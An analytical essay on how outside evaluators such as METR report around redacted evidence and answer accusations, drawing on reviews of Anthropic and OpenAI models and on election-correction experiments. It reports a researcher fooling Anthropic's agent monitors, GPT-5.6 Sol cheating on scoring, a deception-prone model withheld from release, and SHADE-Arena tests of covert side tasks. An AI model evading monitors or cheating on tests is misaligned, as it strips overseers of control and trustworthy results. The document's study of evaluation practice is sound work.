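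METR broadly accepted Anthropic's reasons for the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought two of the labels were inexact, because one "intellectual property" passage contained only commercially sensitive information and the safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

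These questions apply only to text that a company has visibly removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not review whether each of those answers belonged in the public report. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. This and other private information led METR to downgrade one of its objections from significant to minor.

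Anthropic also told METR about faults in its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. Learning this slightly reduced METR's worry about the model but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments. Readers know about both exchanges only because METR described them in its review.

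A document with no redactions can still depend on hidden evidence, so although redaction marks are useful to readers, counting them is a poor way to measure how much a company has withheld. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, there were no marked redactions to judge. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had supplied a private document with some of the evidence behind its claims, including an internal review, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey.

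### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment had much larger gaps. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

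METR's access, which it called unprecedented, had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, and it disclosed the change, so readers know that nobody did the check.

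Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, where graders can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

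When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the company really had doubled its speed, it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

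METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR therefore included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more ability from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

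| Question | METR's answer | What readers can examine | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice as fast as before | The trend on the index, including scores for unreleased models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | About 80%, with great uncertainty | Comments from staff and informal polls | Some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations |
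| Will the acceleration continue? | No obvious bottleneck over the next year | METR's conclusion | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The redactions matter less for the first answer than for the other two. The public index gives 1.9, and METR's overall judgement, which includes the hidden evidence, is about 2. So a reader who distrusted METR completely could still reach a similar estimate from the index alone, with a wide margin of error. But a reader who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue has to rely almost entirely on METR's word.

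Redactions can also distort a report by leaving the weaker evidence in. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people who write code much faster may still wait just as long for a training run. But the estimate is easy to remember and remains public even though better evidence was redacted.

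### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' response

According to METR, Anthropic said it had redacted confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

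Anthropic's explanation is plausible. If METR published exactly how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, other companies could try the same methods, which would help to spread the danger that the evidence describes. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and readers can't tell the difference. METR could tell, and it recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. It also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

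| Question | Five redactions in March | Redactions in November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A few passages in a long report by Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | METR broadly agreed | METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it |
| Balance | Publication would not have helped the public much | Readers depend on METR more than is ideal |
| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Important to METR's conclusions |

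Anthropic could have had a motive to distort the picture in either direction. Rapid acceleration may alarm regulators, but it may also attract investors to a company preparing to sell shares. Anthropic let METR publish a higher figure than the company had given the public in August, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the redactions hid proof of a far greater acceleration.

Critics disagreed about whether to accept redactions in exchange for a published report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not be published otherwise. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give the full report to people who don't depend on the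 company for access. Brinsa was more troubled by how little of the evidence outsiders see, and how late they see it.

METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Critics had already pointed out that it depends on this access. Because METR has something to lose by objecting, its public complaint is more credible. For the same reason, an evaluator's silence about redactions is weak evidence that the redactions were reasonable.

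### "Less than two" or "about two"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this on 14 August, reporting that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used these figures to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

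The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the doubt that the company had expressed in the private version. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was safely below 2. The omission mattered because METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of the omission almost 12 weeks later, when METR pointed it out.

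None of METR's four questions would catch this, because no text was redacted. An evaluator who has both versions should also compare the level of confidence expressed in each. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing so many unflattering facts in the 186-page August report, provided that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check for such omissions, but an evaluator with the private version can, in the sections it reviews.

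### Publishing the evidence or trusting the experts

Ajeya Cotra argues for publishing evidence as well as verdicts because evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so an auditor who approves one tells the public very little. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

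Cotra expects this to have two benefits besides making it easier to judge the evaluators. First, companies could learn from one another how to make AI safer. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately, so they mostly learn from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail for anyone to copy a method. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have less to gain from rapid progress, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.

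Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some trade secrets. She wants competitors to copy one another's safety methods, but Anthropic doesn't want them to copy what makes its research faster. Publishing a study of how a company monitors its AI agents could spread safety methods without helping anyone build a stronger model. In a study of why research is accelerating, however, the evidence about the risk may be nearly the same as the instructions for increasing it.

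The opposing view is that a few trusted experts should see everything and tell everyone else what they conclude. Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators deep access, and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. Companies will show more to someone who has promised to keep it secret. METR probably wouldn't have learned about the failed scan or the faulty experiments if Anthropic had expected to publish every answer. Much of the confidential material also takes an expert to interpret, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so publishing it might not help most readers.

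Confidential review works best when any competent expert would reach the same conclusion. For example, a trustworthy specialist can check whether a company has repaired a known security hole and answer yes or no. Confidential review works less well when experts could reasonably disagree. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it all together. Outside readers could have contributed most on this kind of evidence.

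Sharing secrets with more experts also creates more places from which someone could steal them. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible computer systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can fairly ask how well an evaluator protects what it learns, but weak security is a reason to improve that security rather than to avoid outside review.

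### Whether openness persuades people

Even if publishing evidence makes a conclusion easier to check, it may not make people more willing to accept it. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues had people read about representatives making a decision in a school. They varied how much the readers learned about the process, then measured how far the readers accepted the procedure.

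Openness increased acceptance, but the representatives could do about as well by deciding behind closed doors and carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Opening the meeting gained more acceptance only when the participants behaved almost ideally, listening to one another and arguing on the merits. Real meetings often fall short of that, so opening them may gain little more than a good explanation would.

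Openness can also reduce a decision's legitimacy. In another experiment, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht compared decisions about different public services. Learning about the process did less for a decision's legitimacy when the decision traded off human life and wellbeing than when it concerned culture and leisure. For decisions about life and wellbeing, it sometimes reduced legitimacy. People may know that hospitals have limited budgets but still dislike reading how officials weighed a patient's life against the cost of treatment.

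Many AI safety decisions involve a similar trade-off. For example, a regulator might clear a useful model that has a small chance of helping somebody kill thousands of people. Publishing a full record of the regulator's discussions could make the decision less popular, even if the regulator made it honestly and well. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI evaluations.

These experiments measured only acceptance, which a dishonest official can also win with a persuasive explanation. Giving reasons protects the public only if somebody can check that they are the real reasons. An evaluator might explain its decision to everyone, publish the evidence it safely can, and let people with different interests examine the rest. It could keep its internal discussions private with little harm, since the evidence and the reasoning are what outsiders need to find a mistake.

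### How to report around a gap

The most useful step for an evaluator that can't publish all its evidence would be to give two conclusions, one from the public evidence alone and one from all of it. Readers could then see how much the secret evidence changed the result, and those who distrust the evaluator could rely on the conclusion from public evidence. In the November assessment, the two conclusions would have been close on the speed of progress and probably far apart on the forecast.

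The evaluator should mark each redaction where the text was removed and give its approximate length, the company's reason, the evaluator's opinion of that reason and, if possible, an expiry date. Instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish, but trade secrets become less valuable as rivals catch up, and security holes less dangerous once somebody fixes them. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The results, which METR announced on 22 October, concern the system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has repaired the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

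If the evaluator also publishes a hash of the complete report, readers can confirm that the version the company releases years later is the original.

Until then, the losing side could help choose a second team to examine the full evidence. A government institute with legal powers to demand the documents would be a good choice, though campaigners may distrust the government too.

Evaluators could also use secret evidence to make predictions that everyone can check. An evaluator who has seen a company's internal training results could forecast how its next public model will score on the index, while outsiders make their own forecasts from published data. If the evaluator's forecasts were consistently more accurate, readers would have some reason to think that the hidden evidence was informative and that the evaluator had understood it. If a company objected that a precise forecast would give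 away its plans, the evaluator could publish only a hash of the forecast and reveal the forecast itself on the day the model comes out.

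## Answering an accusation

An evaluator that publishes everything it safely can will still face accusations. Experiments on claims of election fraud suggest that a good refutation weakens belief in the claim it addresses but does little to restore trust in the institution.

### Correcting one claim at a time

Republican Kari Lake narrowly lost Arizona's 2022 election for governor to Democrat Katie Hobbs. Lake and her allies falsely alleged that ballot printing errors in Maricopa County were part of a conspiracy to suppress votes in conservative areas. That December, Carey, Chun and colleagues tested a correction on 2,896 Americans for *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*. Half read an article adapted from an Associated Press fact-check, and the other half read about birdwatching.

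On a four-point scale, the fact-check lowered belief that only conservative areas had problems by 0.27 points, and belief that Hobbs had won through fraud by 0.06 points. It had no measurable effect on confidence in the 2022 or 2020 national elections, or on how common people thought fraud was. The study was large enough to rule out a gain in confidence of more than about 0.02 points. About half of the participants already had the highest possible confidence, so theirs could not rise, but less confident people did not respond differently.

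By late January the first effect had shrunk to 0.11 points and the second was too small to detect. The participants came from all over the country, so many may have cared little about Arizona. A correction of a more famous claim might have had wider effects. Carey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bailard, Porter and Gross in which reading six fact-checks together, all of Trump's claims about the 2020 election, did raise confidence in that election. Three of the six concerned American elections in general, which may explain the increase. The fact-checks that Berlinski and colleagues tested did not restore overall confidence.

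An evaluator that proves it didn't leak a particular question should expect that a suspicious company may still believe it leaked others.

### Explaining the safeguards

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested two broader approaches. In the three weeks before the 2022 midterms, they randomly assigned 3,772 Americans to read one of three sets of five short articles:

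- Republican judges, governors and other officials, including Trump's own attorney general, affirming that Biden had won in 2020
- an explanation of election safeguards, such as the certification of voting machines, from the federal agency responsible for election security
- articles about cooking, hiking and other unrelated subjects

The first approach relies on people who speak against their own side's interest. The researchers call the second "prebunking", because it is meant to reach people before they hear a false claim. But by late 2022 most Americans had been hearing fraud claims for two years, so an explanation may still help after an accusation.

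In February 2023 the researchers repeated the experiment on 2,949 Brazilians. A month earlier, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed Congress. This time the statements came mostly from Bolsonaro's allies, including one of his sons, and the explanation came from Brazil's electoral court.

| Share of people who agreed | Unrelated articles | Statements from the losing side | Explanation of safeguards |
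|---|---|---|---|
| Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner: all Americans in the sample | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| The same: Republicans | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Confident in Brazil's 2022 election: all Brazilians in the sample | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| The same: the third of the sample who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

Statements from other Republicans persuaded about one Republican in nine, and the explanation persuaded about one in 17. These are large effects for a few minutes of reading, but 56% of the Republicans who read the statements still didn't accept Biden's win. In both countries the gains were often largest among the people most inclined to believe in fraud, partly because many of the others had no doubts to begin with. In Brazil the explanation also lowered people's estimates of how common fraud was, but the statements from Bolsonaro's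 allies had no measurable effect on those estimates.

The researchers questioned the Americans again in December and January. Almost all the effects of the Republicans' statements were no longer detectable. The explanation still had a measurable effect on some beliefs about fraud, but no longer on confidence in the count. But none of the later estimates differed measurably from the first ones, so the effects may have faded or may just have been harder to detect with fewer participants.

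A third experiment, in January 2023, tested whether it helps to warn people about liars. Two groups of Americans read similar explanations of safeguards, but one group's articles began with a warning that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters. A third group read unrelated articles. The share who believed false statements about elections was 19.5% in the third group, 12.3% in the group that read the warning, and 10.6% in the group that read the explanation without it. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%.

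The explanation also had a measurable effect on five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud when it was given without the warning, but on none when the warning was included, although the difference between the two versions was usually small enough to be due to chance. A co-author quoted in the Lucy Family Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* suggests that people who are warned "can become more skeptical of the message itself". An evaluator should therefore describe its safeguards and leave out its opinion of its critics' motives.

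Even here, correcting factual beliefs did little to raise confidence. In the third experiment, 84.5% of people who read unrelated articles were confident in the 2024 election, compared with 85.5% of those who read the explanation without the warning.

None of the experiments compared the same facts from a trusted and a distrusted source, so they can't show how much the source mattered. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each page and answer a question about it, so the effects may be smaller outside a survey.

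### Six steps for an evaluator

Suppose a company's model fails a safety test, and the company says that the evaluator rigged it. The evaluator could respond in six steps:

1. State the claim precisely, in words the accuser accepts. Nobody can check "the test was rigged", but anyone with the records can check "the evaluator ran the test 12 times and reported ten of the runs".
2. Say what would prove or disprove the claim before looking. In this case, a request in the company's log with no matching transcript would be strong evidence of a hidden run.
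3. Publish what outsiders can check, such as the registered plan, the list of runs and the individual scores. Explain which safeguards would have exposed a hidden run.
4. Have a body that the accuser trusts repeat the disputed part. It might compare the two sets of logs or re-score a sample of transcripts.
5. Correct any errors visibly. Keep the original report available, list the changes and say whether the verdict is still the same.
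6. Say what nobody can resolve. The logs could show that no run is missing, but not whether the evaluator chose a hard test because it disliked the company.

The third step has the best evidence, since explaining safeguards improved factual beliefs in both countries. The Arizona experiment is a reason to explain the whole system of safeguards as well as the one that answers the accusation. An evaluator that actually follows the safeguards it describes can reuse the explanation in later disputes.

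Some evidence supports the fourth step too, because statements from the losing side persuaded people in both countries, but the stronger argument for it is logical. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator rigged the test. If the evaluator checks its own work, it would report no problem 99% of the time if it was honest and 90% of the time if it wasn't, so that report should reduce the reader's suspicion only to about 19%. If a body chosen by the company would clear an honest test 90% of the time and a rigged one 10% of the time, its clearance should reduce the suspicion from 20% to about 3%.

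The accuser should name this body before it begins work. Carey and colleagues point out that people who contradict their own side can lose standing with it for doing so. A campaign group that confirms a "safe" verdict may lose its supporters' trust. If the group named its experts in advance, others will at least find it harder to dismiss those experts as traitors.

Surveys about election audits by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues support the fifth step, but only indirectly. The other three steps are a matter of judgement, since nobody seems to have tested whether a precise claim, an agreed standard of proof or an admission of uncertainty makes losers more willing to accept a result. These three steps are still worth taking because they make it easier to find out who is right.

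Precise wording can show that a dispute that seems to be about honesty is about a rule. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures. If METR counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. If METR had published only one figure, a critic could have accused it of picking the rule that suited it. Because METR published both, the critic is left to argue about which rule is better.

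### A visible revision

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good example of the fifth step, although METR was revising its own criticisms. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

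The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why that sentence was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR learned this from private correspondence with Anthropic, and readers of the public report could not have discovered it. METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements but the report left out that word, which slightly overstated the result.

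METR began the review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two finished versions on 27 April. The original version assessed the report as it stood. The updated version left out the two objections above, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and add the missing word. An appendix to each version lists the differences. METR published both versions and recommended that readers use the original. It had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report in March (METR, 2026), and listed the differences in the same way.

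Publishing both versions lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong and which criticisms METR withdrew, and why. Publishing only the updated version would have left the miscounted answer out of the record, and publishing only the original would have given Anthropic no credit for a correction.

METR removed the objections too early, before Anthropic had made the changes. METR promised a further review if the new public version affected its opinions, but it would be safer to mark an objection as "correction promised" and delete it only once the correction is public, which would also give the company a reason to make the correction quickly.

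Both versions included the most serious objections. For example, METR still thought that "below 50%" was far too broad a category to establish a very low risk. But it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

### Do losing developers accept findings?

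Anthropic's response is one of the better-documented cases of a developer accepting an adverse finding, but the terms favoured the company. Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact sensitive information, although METR could tell readers if anything was redacted. Anthropic used neither power. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

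Accepting the review was easy for Anthropic, because METR rejected the argument but agreed with the conclusion. The case doesn't show what the company would have done if METR had called the model dangerous.

OpenAI's terms for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol were tighter. METR states that it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. OpenAI approved a post that drew attention to its model's cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the post also called it a positive sign that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour itself. If OpenAI did influence the post, the praise is more suspect than the criticism. In either case, OpenAI's approval doesn't show that it agreed with the findings.

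In another case, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. This work was part of the pilot with four companies, which had "no editorial control" over the public report, so Anthropic gave up a veto before it knew the result.

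In the case where a developer gave up the most by accepting a bad result, no outside evaluator is known to have been involved. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The episode shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of a bad result, but it provides little evidence about whether the developer would do so for a result it could blame on somebody else.

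Casper and three co-authors found that developers occasionally act on outside warnings. A developer would show much stronger acceptance by agreeing beforehand to be bound by an outside verdict, then complying after losing. There is no clear public example of a leading AI company doing this.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies behind the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Each contract could still specify what happens when the company disputes a finding, including who repeats the disputed part and how long that may take. The company will be more willing to accept fair terms before it has seen a bad result.

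### Protecting true accusations

An evaluator that has gamed a test could use all six steps to deflect a true accusation. It could word the accusation so narrowly that it becomes false, demand proof that only its own staff could supply, or call the most damaging question unresolvable. Explaining its safeguards would make these tactics more persuasive.

The experiments on corrections don't address this danger. The researchers counted a rise in confidence as a success, which was reasonable because the claims of widespread fraud were false. The true statements that participants learned to recognise were about how officials protect elections. The researchers didn't give participants a true allegation of fraud to see whether the explanation made them dismiss it.

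A high success rate can also hide the problem. Suppose an evaluator receives 100 false accusations and ten true ones, and dismisses 95 of the false ones and four of the true ones. It can correctly say that 96% of its dismissals were right, even though it dismissed 40% of the true accusations. An outside body could look for these mistakes by reinvestigating a random sample of the dismissed accusations. If it reopened 20 of the 99, it would have a 60% chance of including at least one of the four true ones. If it reopened 40, the chance would be 88%.

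Evaluators should also keep a public list of accusations that separates "refuted" from "not proved". The anonymous claim that Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets should be listed as "not proved". A company or evaluator that lists such a claim as refuted discourages anyone with evidence from coming forward.

Often only an insider has that evidence. World Bank staff reported irregularities in *Doing Business* to people with the power to investigate. The supposed former Meta employee posted an accusation on a website, where nobody could confirm the writer's identity or ask for documents.

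Protected whistleblowing lets an insider safely give evidence to a named outside recipient, such as a regulator, who confirms the insider's identity and examines the documents without revealing the name. Nondisclosure agreements need an exception for such reports, and the employer must face a penalty for retaliation. The protection should cover honest mistakes but not forged documents, so that it doesn't become a safe way to smear an evaluator. It should apply to staff on both sides, since an evaluator's employee may know that a manager softened a finding to keep a client.

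Existing law covers only part of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act, and requires large developers to let them report anonymously. It might not protect an engineer who reports a rigged coding benchmark or an evaluator's employee who reports pressure from a client.

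Whistleblowers and other accusers also need a way to appeal if the evaluator rejects their claim. An appeal body should be able to see confidential evidence, reword the claim if the evaluator has made it too narrow, and reopen a case when new evidence appears. Without these powers, it could only check whether the evaluator had followed its own procedure. It should also not depend on the evaluator or the company for money.

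Companies have some bodies that could do part of this work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report and recommended that it do so next time. The six companies in the White House agreement also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Such a committee could hear a complaint that managers had pressed an auditor to change a finding. But its members would still owe duties to the company, so a campaigner who thinks a "safe" verdict is false would have good reason to want to appeal to someone outside the company.
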